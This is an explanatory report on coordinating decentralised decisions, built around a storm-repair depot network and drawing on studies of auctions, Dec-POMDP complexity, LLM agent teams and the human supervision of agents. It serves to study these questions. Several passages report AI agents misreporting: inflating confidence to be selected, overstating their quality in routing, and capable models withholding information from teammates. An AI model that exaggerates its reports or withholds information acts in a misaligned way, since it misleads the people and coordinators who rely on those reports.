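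*Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) notes that the resulting plan scores at least 50% of the best possible total. This guarantee applies to scores and does not limit travel time to twice the minimum. In the example, each crew may take one fault, and a fault might score 40 minus the travel time in minutes. With that scoring, the algorithm produces the same 60-minute plan as the simple auction. That plan scores 60, and the best one scores 73.

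The guarantee also requires that a job never becomes more valuable because other jobs are already on the list. Repairs can break this condition, for example when a remote fault is worth the drive only if the crew is already going to a fault next to it. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) met a similar problem with satellites and adjusted the bids to compensate. The original algorithm stops only after a set number of rounds without new messages, which took too long to meet the satellites' planning deadline.

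*Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) identifies new jobs that appear midway as another difficulty. In a storm, new faults may arrive faster than the tables settle. The depots could freeze each crew's next job and let the algorithm rearrange only the later ones.

### Negotiation, voting and exceptions

In an auction, someone has to define the job before anyone can bid, but negotiation lets the parties change the terms. One chief might lend a crew on condition that the other takes over a fault on the boundary, an exchange that a bid form would not have allowed for. Negotiation also takes time and may not end in agreement. The AI coding agents that discussed rounding in all ten of their runs never settled it.

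Voting suits a choice that binds everyone, such as whether all depots change shifts at six or at eight. Each vote counts equally, however much the voter stands to lose, so seven depots with a slight preference can outvote five for which the change would be a serious problem. A vote should not decide whether a power line is safe to switch on, because a single crew still working on the line must be able to keep it off.

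A coordinator can handle the cases that are left over, such as a hospital job that nobody bids for, or two depots that both claim the last spare crew. The coordinator needs to know everyone's plans to decide such cases well, so this method comes last in the table even though it may be used only a few times a night. The coordinator could be an AI system. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) tested manager agents based on GPT-5 on 20 simulated workflows. The agents could reach the goal, respect the constraints or finish quickly, but they did not reliably do all three together. Newer models may do better.

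### Why no general method is cheap

Each of these methods gives something up, such as speed, the best total or the ability to handle jobs that depend on each other. A result in computer science explains why nobody should expect a method that is general, exact and cheap. It concerns a model called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which consists of:

- a set of possible states, such as which lines are down and where each crew is
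- two or more agents, each with its own possible actions
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions
- an observation for each agent, which may reveal only part of the state
- one reward that all the agents share, such as the number of customers with power

A solution gives every agent a rule for what to do given whatever it has observed so far. The best set of rules produces the highest expected reward over a fixed number of steps, called a finite horizon.

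In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000) proved that deciding whether any set of rules can earn a given reward is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of problems whose proposed answers a computer can check in exponential time, and the NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. No algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially.

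Even in a small problem, the number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose two depots, A and B, each see one of two signals at every step and then choose between two actions. Over three steps, each depot's rule must cover 14 possible histories, which gives 16,384 possible rules per depot and 268 million pairs. Over five steps, there are about 2 × 10³⁷ pairs. A single decision-maker could work backwards from the last step and find the best action for each situation separately. With two decision-makers, A's best action depends on B's entire rule, including what B would do after signals that A never sees.

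The proof uses a puzzle about tiles. Two agents each see the position of one square on an enormous grid and choose a tile for it, without knowing which square the other has. They lose if the squares are neighbours and the tiles do not match. They can be sure of winning only if they have agreed on a matching pattern for the whole grid, and deciding whether such a pattern exists is NEXP-complete.

The result does not mean that organisations should centralise, because a control room that wrote the best possible rules for the depots in advance would face the same problem. The difficulty comes from depots acting on different information. With free and instant communication, as in team theory, the problem would be easier, though still hard if the depots' shared information were incomplete.

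It also doesn't show how hard the problem is for a particular network. Matching crews to faults with known travel times is much simpler, and Bertsekas's auction can do it efficiently even for large numbers of them. Weak coupling between agents also makes the problem easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem becomes NP-complete, which is still hard but much less so, if no agent's actions affect another's surroundings or observations and the agents' observations together reveal the full state. This is a reason to draw district boundaries where few circuits cross them.

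Approximate methods exist, but they are not generally guaranteed to be fast. For problems without a final step, *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives a method that gets within any chosen distance of the best result in finite time, though that time could be far longer than a storm lasts. An organisation has to choose a method that suits its decisions and test it on past cases, and it should distrust any supplier who promises the best plan for every network.

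### An experiment with teams of language models

Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, compared three ways to coordinate AI agents in a simulated game. Four defenders tried to keep two or four intruders out of a region for 40 seconds. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, made decisions for each intruder once a second. The same model guided the defenders, who could chase an intruder, guard a position or search for intruders, in one of three arrangements:

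- In the commander team, one defender's model gave everyone their tasks.
- In the consensus team, each defender scored its possible tasks with a formula that its model could adjust. The scores served as bids in a single-task version of Choi and colleagues' auction.
- In the independent team, each defender used the same kind of bids but simply took the task it had scored highest.

The researchers ran 900 games under five network conditions: a perfect network, random message loss, bursts of message loss, a compromised defender that reported a false position for an intruder, and short-range radio. The first results column covers the four conditions without false reports, and the other columns show the change from the perfect network in percentage points.

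| Team | Games in which an intruder got in | Loss in bursts | False reports | Short-range radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 15% | 0 | +5 | −2 |
| Independent | 29% | +8 | +3 | +12 |
| Commander | 32% | +10 | +12 | +18 |

Random message loss made little difference to any team. Of the other changes, only the commander team's 18-point rise under short-range radio is clearly more than chance. The consensus team's overall advantage is better established.

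The auction worked by preventing duplicated effort. On the perfect network, two or more independent defenders had the same task in 68% of the once-a-second checks, even though they shared what they saw. This never happened in the consensus team. With short-range radio, it happened in the consensus team in 27% of checks, because defenders need to exchange bids to settle conflicts and could not always do so.

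The commander team rarely duplicated work either, but its model almost never sent anyone to search, so intruders went unseen for longer. The result may therefore reflect this model's weakness as a commander as much as a weakness of central control. When a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, commanded the team, intruders got in during 8 of 60 games on the perfect network, compared with 15 under the cheaper model. With false reports, the numbers were 4 and 22. The researchers did not test the stronger commander with short-range radio.

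They also varied how much authority the models had over the bids. At low authority, a model chose from four prepared sets of weights, rated each intruder's priority as low, medium or high, and named up to three preferred tasks. At high authority, it set 12 weights itself and could reduce the value of chasing an intruder to zero. With the cheaper model, high authority raised the share of games in which an intruder got in from 15% to 53%. On the perfect network with four intruders, the cheaper model at high authority let an intruder in during 23 of 30 games, compared with 7 for the stronger model. The stronger model's result was about the same as the cheaper model's at low authority.

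High authority clearly harmed the cheaper model, and the stronger model handled it far better. But the stronger model never played at low authority, so the experiment cannot show how the extra authority affected it.

A smaller test of five games per team included birds and civilian drones as well as intruders, and the models saw a picture of each object. The stronger model at high authority ignored the birds and nearly all the civilian drones. When the researchers showed the intruders as drones built from stuffed birds, it ignored them in 59% of its answers. Adding a one-sentence warning to its instructions reduced that to zero. Authority to drop a task is therefore useful only when the model recognises what it sees, because otherwise it may ignore a real intruder.

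The game paused while the models were thinking, so it did not measure how much slow decisions hurt performance. It also involved no people. The most useful idea from the game for the depots is to let a dispatch agent choose between prepared priorities before letting it rewrite the formula it uses to calculate its bids.

### Bidders, rule-setters and arbiters

People can bid in an auction. A crew chief, for example, knows about the flooded bridge and can change a travel estimate from 12 minutes to 50. But chiefs cannot bid on everything, because if the network auctioned all sixteen choices of fault it makes each hour, every chief would receive an announcement about every four minutes. Dispatch agents could instead bid for the chiefs, using travel times that the chiefs can correct, and ask them only about loans.

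People can also set the rules before the storm, with managers deciding what a bid measures, how much more a hospital counts than a street of houses, and which limits no agent may change. Ullah and colleagues similarly fixed a minimum value for chasing any known intruder, which models at low authority could not remove. A utility could fix a minimum value for hospital faults, so that no agent could drop one by scoring it badly.

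People acting as arbiters settle cases that the rules leave open. The control room operator choosing between two depots' claims on a crew needs to see both bids and what each depot would do without the crew. If no depot bid for a job, the operator needs their reasons, which depots can give using Smith's "busy", "ineligible" and "low ranking" replies. The same person should not bid and arbitrate, because a chief who bids for crews has an interest in how disputes over them are settled.

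### When bidders are dishonest

Adjustable prices are guaranteed to lead to the best plan only if crews report their true travel times. Suppose crew C does not want the 24-minute drive to fault 3 and claims it would take 40. The plan that now looks best sends B to fault 3 instead. C saves two or four minutes, B drives 17 minutes longer, and the total travel time rises from 47 to 60 minutes.

AI agents also exaggerate when they have a reason to. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models how confident they were in work they had already done, then told them that a coordinator would select the most confident agents and that selection was valuable. Average reported confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95.8% of the eligible agents raised theirs above the cut-off.

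Rewarding accurate confidence as well reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cut-off. Zhou and colleagues explain that exaggerating by *d* brings a net gain whenever the benefit of being selected, *b*, is greater than the penalty, *ηd*², where *η* is the weight of the accuracy reward. Near the cut-off, a tiny exaggeration is enough to be selected, and its penalty is close to zero.

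One solution is to charge the winner for the value everyone else loses because it won. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms do this, and *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes them as making honesty the best strategy whatever others do. Suppose a spare crew is worth 50 points to Depot 3 and 60 to Depot 5. If Depot 3 claims 90, it wins the crew but pays 60 points, the value Depot 5 lost, for something worth only 50 to it. The charge discourages exaggeration only if depots care about the points. If they have a fixed number to last the whole storm, they also have a reason to save them, and the guarantee that honesty is best no longer holds exactly.

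Zhou and colleagues tested such a charge together with random audits and a payment that cancelled out the benefit of being selected. The agents also had a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible answer. Only 0.8% crossed the cut-off, compared with 75.3% when agents had the tool but were rewarded only for accuracy. A simpler version without the charge did almost as well, at 2.1%. Both versions require knowing exactly how much an agent gains from selection. A utility could perhaps work that out for software, but hardly for a crew chief.

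The choice of rule matters even without payments. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had agents rank the partners they wanted. Under a rule called the Boston mechanism, which favours those who rank a given partner first, agents who misstated their preferences often got a better match at others' expense. Misstatements often backfired under a more complicated rule.

For most decisions in the storm, it is easier to ask for bids that someone can check. Software can compare a promised arrival time with the truck's position and use each depot's record to correct its next estimate. Claims about quality also need checking. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) simulated ten agents, three of which greatly overstated their quality. Choosing the agent with the highest claim gave an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 from choosing at random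 and 0.95 from using verified scores. Trusting the agents' claims did worse than choosing at random in 10 of 36 variations of the simulation, mainly when at least 30% of the agents exaggerated greatly.

A chief's claim that no crew is free is harder to verify, because the chief may be keeping one back for a fault that seems likely. The network could let each depot openly hold one crew in reserve, so its chief has less reason to hide one.

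## What coordination costs

Every method of keeping local decisions compatible takes time or money that could have gone into the work. For example, a chief who spends time comparing bids for a crew has less time to direct one. The costs take five forms.

| Cost | In the storm | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Eleven depots read and answer one request for a crew | Messages per decision, and minutes spent on them |
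| Waiting | A repaired circuit stays off until the last crew reports | Idle crew-hours |
| Duplicated or conflicting work | Two crews drive to the same fault | Jobs that someone repeats or undoes |
| Lost context | "Passable unless it rains again" becomes "passable" in a summary | Errors due to a fact that someone else had |
| Computing | Each dispatch agent rereads what the others have written | Tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes |

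Connecting *n* depots through a coordinator takes *n* links, while connecting every pair directly takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2. For the 12 depots, that is 12 links against 66. Suppose each link takes two minutes an hour at each end. The coordinator then spends 24 minutes an hour on messages and each depot spends two, for a total of 48. Without a coordinator, each depot has 11 links and spends 22 minutes an hour, nearly as much as the coordinator would, for a total of 264. The 66 links are an upper limit, because depots that share no circuits or crews seldom need to exchange messages.

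### How much faster a larger group can work

Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to predict how much faster a job runs on several processors, covers only the work that has to happen in sequence. If members can split a share *p* of the work, the speed-up with *n* members is:

1/[(1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*]

Suppose one crew would need ten hours to restore a circuit. Eight of those hours are repairs that crews can share, and two are inspection and switching, which have to happen in order. Four crews finish in four hours, 2.5 times as fast as one crew. Adding four more crews saves only one more hour, and no number of crews can finish in less than two hours.

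Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but a bigger storm causes more faults for extra crews to repair. *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (2008) explains that Gustafson's law covers this case, where the work grows with the number of crews. Under Gustafson's law, eight crews that spend a fifth of their time on steps that must happen in sequence complete work that would take one crew 6.6 times as long.

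Neither law includes the effort of keeping members' information consistent. According to *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020), Neil Gunther pointed out in 1993 that in a large system this effort can exceed the work that new members add. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) writes his law in this form:

*S*(*n*) = *n*/[1 + *a*(*n* − 1) + *bn*(*n* − 1)]

The constant *a* measures contention, which is waiting for something that only one member can use at a time, such as the mobile crane. The constant *b* measures the delay in reconciling members' copies of shared information, such as the depots' maps of where crews are. The *b* term grows with the number of pairs of members, as the number of links between equals does. If *b* is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with *a* as the share of work that must be done in sequence.

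| Members | Speed-up with *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0 | Speed-up with *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 3.5 |

With both costs, twenty members are slower than five. *A Methodology for Optimizing Multithreaded System Scalability on Multi-cores* (2011) stresses this difference from Amdahl's law, under which an extra member may not help but never slows the work. The best size is √[(1 − *a*)/*b*], which is about ten here. If the depots could cut *b* to a quarter of its value, for example by updating only their neighbours, the best size would double to about twenty and the speed-up would reach 6.9.

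An organisation can estimate both constants from its own trials, because the formula rearranges to (*n*/*S* − 1)/(*n* − 1) = *a* + *bn*. In the table, the left side is 0.10 for five members and 0.15 for ten. Five extra members add 0.05, so *b* is 0.01. Subtracting 5*b* from 0.10 gives *a* = 0.05. Real measurements will not fall exactly on a line, so the organisation should test more than two group sizes.

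### Coding teams with and without a plan

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether AI teams obey such limits. Teams of one to five agents, all running the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2), wrote a mathematics library, a program to analyse sales data and a program to draw graphics. Each project had twenty parts, some of which formed a chain in which each part needed the one before it. The chain had two parts in the most divisible version, ten in the mixed version and sixteen in the most sequential one. With five agents, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times respectively.

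In one experiment, a program assigned the parts before the agents started and gave each chain to a single agent. In the other, the agents claimed parts for themselves and discussed who would do what. The researchers ran every combination five times.

| Median result | Parts assigned in advance | Agents choose their own parts |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests along the way | 4 | 19 |
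| Wait for the slowest member in each round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |
| Increase in tokens minus speed-up | 0.02 | 1.17 |

The typical self-organising team was slower than one agent working alone. Its members edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's finished work and started parts before the earlier ones were ready. In one run, three agents claimed the same function, and one planned to round to three decimal places while another planned to use two. Self-organising teams also had more rounds in which agents talked but finished nothing, and one agent announced thirteen times in a row that it was still blocked.

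Slow members delayed assigned teams more, because nobody could take over a slow agent's parts. The delay was longer when the project contained a long chain of dependent parts. Large computing systems reduce such delays by giving a late task to a second machine and using whichever result arrives first. A depot could do the same with two routing agents, but it could hardly send two crews to do the same job.

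On the most sequential projects, assigned teams had a plan but still used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent and worked only 1.13 times as fast. Larger self-organising teams used more tokens than smaller ones but were no faster.

The comparison shows the value of a good plan more than the value of a coordinator. The researchers had specified which parts depended on which, so an ordinary program could divide the work at almost no cost. A control room would have to discover the dependencies and keep the plan current, and both would add to its costs. But the experiment's rules also favoured the self-organising teams. The researchers excluded and repeated runs that hit the limit on rounds, and all 91 repeats were for self-organising teams.

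### When a team does better than one agent

Kim and colleagues measured results on a wider range of work, using the four types of team that the storm network's arrangements follow. The current version of the study covers 260 configurations of nine models, six sets of tasks and five arrangements, which are the four team types and a single agent. Teams usually had three working agents, and the centralised and hybrid types also had a coordinator. The researchers gave teams and single agents the same overall limit on steps, so a single agent could take more steps than any one team member.

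The table shows each team's change in success rate relative to the single agent. For example, +80.8% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
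| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Across all tasks and types of team, the average change was −0.3%. Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could study the news, another the company's filings and a third the effects on its operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make an object in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. The team made one agent responsible for the recipe and another for the inventory, although the lookup took no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

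A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a decentralised team 26.1, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Single agents had about three times as many successes per token as centralised or decentralised teams, and five times as many as hybrid ones. These figures cannot show whether equals need more messages than a coordinator as a network grows, because a team of three has three links either way. Kim and colleagues estimate that turns rise with roughly the 1.7th power of team size, so doubling a team would more than triple the number of turns. They tested up to nine agents, and the best number depended on the model and the type of team.

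Other experiments also found that coordination had drawbacks but no benefits. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* (2026) divided a simulated Mars rover's decisions between agents for telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning. Together, the agents used more time and tokens than one model with all the information, and were no more accurate. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), two models working together did worse than one alone. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) compared 11 models working alone and in pairs, and found that the penalty for pairing depended on both the type of task and the model's capability.

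### What the error figures mean

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams, whose members never check each other's work, amplify errors by a factor of 17.2. The factor is 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams, where the coordinator can catch a mistake before it enters the final answer.

These numbers are estimates, from the agents' logs, of the extra work that arises when failures spread through a team. They do not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed at 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate of 53.4%. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. A coordinator's checks therefore saved a lot of work but had a much smaller effect on final results.

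### Predicting which arrangement will work

Kim and colleagues used their results to build a formula that predicts success from the model, the task and measures of coordination. It explains about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations they held back when fitting it (*R*² = 0.373). A simpler formula that uses only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add little.

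The full formula picks the best arrangement for 87% of the held-back configurations, compared with 20% for guessing and 54% for a rule that uses only capability. It can do this even when its predictions are inaccurate, because it only has to rank the arrangements correctly. If it predicts 50% for a centralised team and 45% for a single agent, and the real figures are 70% and 65%, it is 20 points too low on both but still picks the better one. The held-back cases came from the same six sets of tasks as the rest of the data, so the 87% may not apply to repair work. When the researchers tried the formula on three newer models doing web research, it ranked the hybrid team first every time, but that team was never the best.

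A rougher rule held up better, which was that teams seldom helped once a single agent succeeded at more than about 45% of the tasks. This rule was right for 94% of the combinations of model and task in the software and command-line tests. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, describes it as a practical selection rule and not a universal principle. The rule has exceptions even among the averages in the table, where decentralised teams improved on a single agent that succeeded at 62.9% of office tasks. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because a success rate of 80% can rise by at most a quarter, while one of 35% could nearly triple.

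The three newer models fit the rule. GPT-5.2 succeeded at 45% of the web research tasks alone and 48% in its best team. Working in a team raised Gemini 3 Pro from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. As models improve, a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time on more kinds of work, so a team that was worth using last year may not be now. An organisation may find that a team helps again if it gives the better model harder work, so it has to repeat the measurement with each new model and task.

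### More agents or more attempts

Part of a team's apparent advantage can come from having more attempts at the problem. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies to separate this effect from the benefit of working together. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single agent that answered once. The team's advantage disappeared in 53 of them when the single agent could answer several times and take the most common answer.

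Debate between agents can take extra computation and still give worse results than a simple vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues (not the Choi of the auction algorithm) that covered 14 combinations of model and test. One agent answering once was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. A vote on the five agents' answers before they debated was right 74.7% of the time.

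Debate uses more tokens than the same number of agents answering separately, because each agent has to read what the others wrote. If prompts and answers are equally long, two rounds of debate between five agents use as many tokens as 20 separate answers.

Discussion, like review, can lower accuracy by changing right answers to wrong ones. Suppose a round of discussion corrects 30% of members' wrong answers but spoils 10% of their right ones. Members who start at 60% accuracy rise to 66%, while members who start at 90% fall to 84%. The break-even point is a starting accuracy of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. This may help explain why strong agents gain less from teams, although the calculation assumes that members change their minds at the same rate regardless of how many colleagues disagree with them.

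The case for teams is stronger when a job is too long for one agent. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes the debate between those who favour single agents and those who favour teams. Tran and Kiela found that a single agent uses a fixed budget better than agents that pass summaries to each other. Other researchers completed a million-step task without an error by giving each agent one step.

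The two findings are compatible if an agent becomes less reliable as its record of the job grows. Suppose its chance of an error is 0.01% at the first step, 0.02% at the second and so on, and each hand-over to a fresh agent has a 2% chance of losing something essential. One agent would complete a 20-step job 98% of the time, and two agents with ten steps each would complete it 97% of the time. For a 100-step job, one agent would succeed 60% of the time, and ten agents with ten steps each would succeed 79% of the time. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* measured both kinds of loss on a bookkeeping task and used the measurements to predict how long a job must be for splitting it to be worthwhile.

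### When each member knows only part of the answer

In most of these experiments, one agent could have had all the information. The depots differ because each has local information that the others lack. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when AI teams have to combine such information. They built problems from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software, and for each problem they identified a small set of facts that was enough to solve it, but only if none was missing. One tax problem, for instance, required the fact that a worker called George had received $5,012.

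In tests of eight models in three situations, the success rate fell by 22.9 percentage points when the facts were divided among several agents instead of all given to one. It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents also had to find their facts in the original documents.

One cause was a coordinator that asked narrow questions. In the financial problems, teams did better when members spoke in turn than when a coordinator chose who spoke and what to ask them. The difference was 17.8 points when each member had one fact and 31.4 points when one member had all the facts but one. In repeat runs where the coordinator only invited the same members to contribute, concentrating the facts no longer widened the difference significantly. A control room could make the same mistake by asking a chief only whether a crew is free, because the chief would say yes without mentioning the bridge.

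Irrelevant messages could do even more harm. In one version of the tax problems, some members had long documents but none of the necessary facts. Their teams succeeded 21.2% of the time. When the researchers deleted those members' messages and asked for a new decision, success rose to 68.9%. Very short messages also hurt. On legal problems, raising the message limit from 32 tokens (about 25 words) to 128 (about 100 words) increased success from 55.3% to 78.6%. Raising it to 256 brought no further gain.

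Training can help teams coordinate. Park and colleagues trained a small model by rewarding only the final decision, and team members began to include more of their colleagues in the discussion. The model's average score on new financial problems for teams of four rose from 25.5% to 40.8%. In a separate experiment, a model trained on one kind of legal problem barely improved on another.

The 22.9 points don't measure what an organisation would lose by decentralising, because the single model received every fact without having to collect it, and the researchers used only problems that a model with all the facts had solved at least once. A control room has to gather the facts from twelve depots, which takes effort, so in the terms of the two-depot model its *q* is well below 100%.

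Agents may also withhold useful information. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible team result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Both had instructions to maximise the group's revenue, and they lost nothing by helping. Several capable models withheld information anyway. Small incentives to share helped these models, and explicit procedures helped models that were willing to cooperate but less able.

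### People, and people with AI

Researchers have used ELICIT, a game about an invented terrorist plot, to compare hierarchies with flat groups of people. In *Knowledge Sharing as a Contingency in the Design of Counterterrorism Organizations* (Nissen and Leweling, 2010), four teams of 17 people played the game four times each. The software gave each player four of 68 clues over ten minutes, and the team had to work out who would attack what, where and when. Players could post clues on a shared screen or send them to each other, but could not talk.

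In a hierarchy, one leader had four deputies, each responsible for one of the questions and for three analysts. In an "edge" team, nobody had a fixed role or a superior. One team played only as a hierarchy and one only as an edge team. The other two switched halfway, in opposite orders, so that practice would not favour either arrangement. The software recorded how quickly and accurately people identified the plot.

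Nissen and Leweling expected the edge teams to do better and learn faster. With only four teams, however, a difference between arrangements could easily reflect who was on each team. The players were mostly graduate students with military or government experience, so they were more like intelligence analysts than crew chiefs.

Other experiments with people suggest that the best group structure depends on the problem. Closely connected groups explore more information but fewer solutions. A central person can sometimes help by keeping the others from copying each other too soon. In further runs of ELICIT, the effect of structure also depended strongly on how much the players trusted each other.

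None of these experiments put people and AI agents in one network. Park and colleagues state that they did not evaluate human-AI teams, and the coding and benchmark studies used only agents. The studies of mixed decisions described earlier mostly paired one person with one system, which leaves out the links between several people and several agents. The storm network is larger and more varied than any of the teams here, so its *a* and *b* will have to come from its own trials.

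### Deciding whether to add a member

The evidence supports starting with one decider and making each addition justify its cost:

1. Measure one person or agent on past cases, and record accuracy, time and cost.
2. Give that decider the budget a team would use. An agent can answer several times and take the most common answer, and a person can have longer to think.
3. Use the dependency matrix to find parts of the work that separate. Add members only there, and keep each chain of dependent steps with one member.
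4. Add one or two members at a time, and stop when the next one costs more than it contributes.
5. Divide the total cost, including people's time and failed attempts, by the number of correct results.

Suppose a depot tests three ways of ranking faults and gets these results:

| Arrangement | Cost per case | Correct | Cost per correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one answer | £0.40 | 80% | £0.50 |
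| One agent, most common of four answers | £1.60 | 86% | £1.86 |
| Team of three agents | £1.60 | 88% | £1.82 |

The single answer costs the least per correct result, but the choice also depends on the cost of mistakes. The team costs £1.20 more per case than the single answer and gets eight more cases in a hundred right, so each extra correct ranking costs £15. If a wrong ranking wastes an hour of a crew's time, the mistake costs far more than £15.

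The team's lead of two percentage points over four answers from one agent may be luck. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared two ways for customer-service agents to share what they had learned. With only 8 to 17 informative pairs of runs, it detected no benefit over agents that did not coordinate. The depot would need about 2,200 separate cases for each arrangement to be reasonably sure of a two-point difference, or fewer if it tried both arrangements on the same cases. Until it has those results, the single agent is the better choice, because it costs the same and leaves one record to audit instead of three.

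## How much people can supervise, and what happens beyond that

Every agent an organisation adds needs some supervision. A supervisor's span of control is the number of people or AI agents they can oversee adequately. It depends on how often each one needs attention and for how long. An experienced crew chief might call the control room twice a night, so one operator can oversee many chiefs.

AI agents are harder to keep up with. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents wrote six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that this speed and volume can strain legal accountability even when one person oversees one agent. The strain is worst for tasks that are easy to do but hard to check, such as lending a crew.

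### Fan-out

Roboticists estimate how many robots one person can run with a formula called fan-out, which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits to Olsen and Goodrich:

fan-out = (unattended time ÷ attention time) + 1

Unattended time is how long a robot can work acceptably on its own, and attention time is how long the person then spends on it. If a dispatch agent can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one person can supervise seven such agents, because while one works alone for 12 minutes, the supervisor can give the other six 2 minutes each.

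This is an upper limit, because it leaves the supervisor no time to switch between agents. If the supervisor needs a minute to recall what each depot was doing, attention time rises to three minutes and fan-out falls to 5.

The seven agents would also have to take strict turns needing help. If the times vary at random around the same averages, some requests coincide, and each agent waits about three minutes for attention even though the supervisor is idle nearly a fifth of the time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) makes a similar point about robots that learn to handle objects. From tests of single robots, it estimates that helping ten of them would take 8.5% to 31% of an operator's time, but it warns that these averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long a robot may wait.

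Giving one instruction to many agents raises fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise. An operator can tell twelve dispatch agents to put hospitals first as quickly as one. But exceptions, such as a blocked road at one depot, still need individual attention.

### Trials with robot swarms

In an early experiment by Olsen and Wood, described in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight. They expected this number to depend heavily on the task, and later trials support that.

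*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied field exercises that DARPA ran at US Army urban training sites. One commander completed the missions with a swarm of 100 robots of different kinds. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, though only for a few minutes at a time, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. The exercises show that one person can direct a large swarm, but not that they can check 100 separate decisions.

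Sudden changes in the number of robots can also affect operators' accuracy and workload. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones and asked them the colour of one that disappeared. Adding eight drones between clips made people less accurate than they were when the number stayed the same. Adding two or four had no clear effect on accuracy. After small reductions, people often still reported a higher workload, as if they had not yet recovered from the larger swarm.

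Software could easily spot a missing drone, so the task measures attention more than supervision. Still, a control room that has to move depots between operators would do better to move one or two at a time than six at once.

### Trials with AI agents

People who supervise AI agents usually handle far fewer than 100. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Three at a time was the most common number, although one had used 20 for small, separate jobs. They sometimes failed to notice that an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer, and lost track of which agent was doing what.

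Long and colleagues then built a tool that showed how tasks depended on each other, logged each agent's work and flagged agents that needed attention. In a test with 16 developers, those using the tool completed short tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised about one more agent at peak. They did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting agents. A better display can therefore raise the number of agents a person keeps busy without making the agents' work easier to check.

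*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined how 36 participants checked agents' work. They ran tests and inspected what the agents had produced, but these checks did not provide the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Participants were about equally confident on every task, even though they found far more defects on some than on others. Giving agents smaller tasks may help. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), 17 developers gave agents relatively small tasks, which made the results easier to review.

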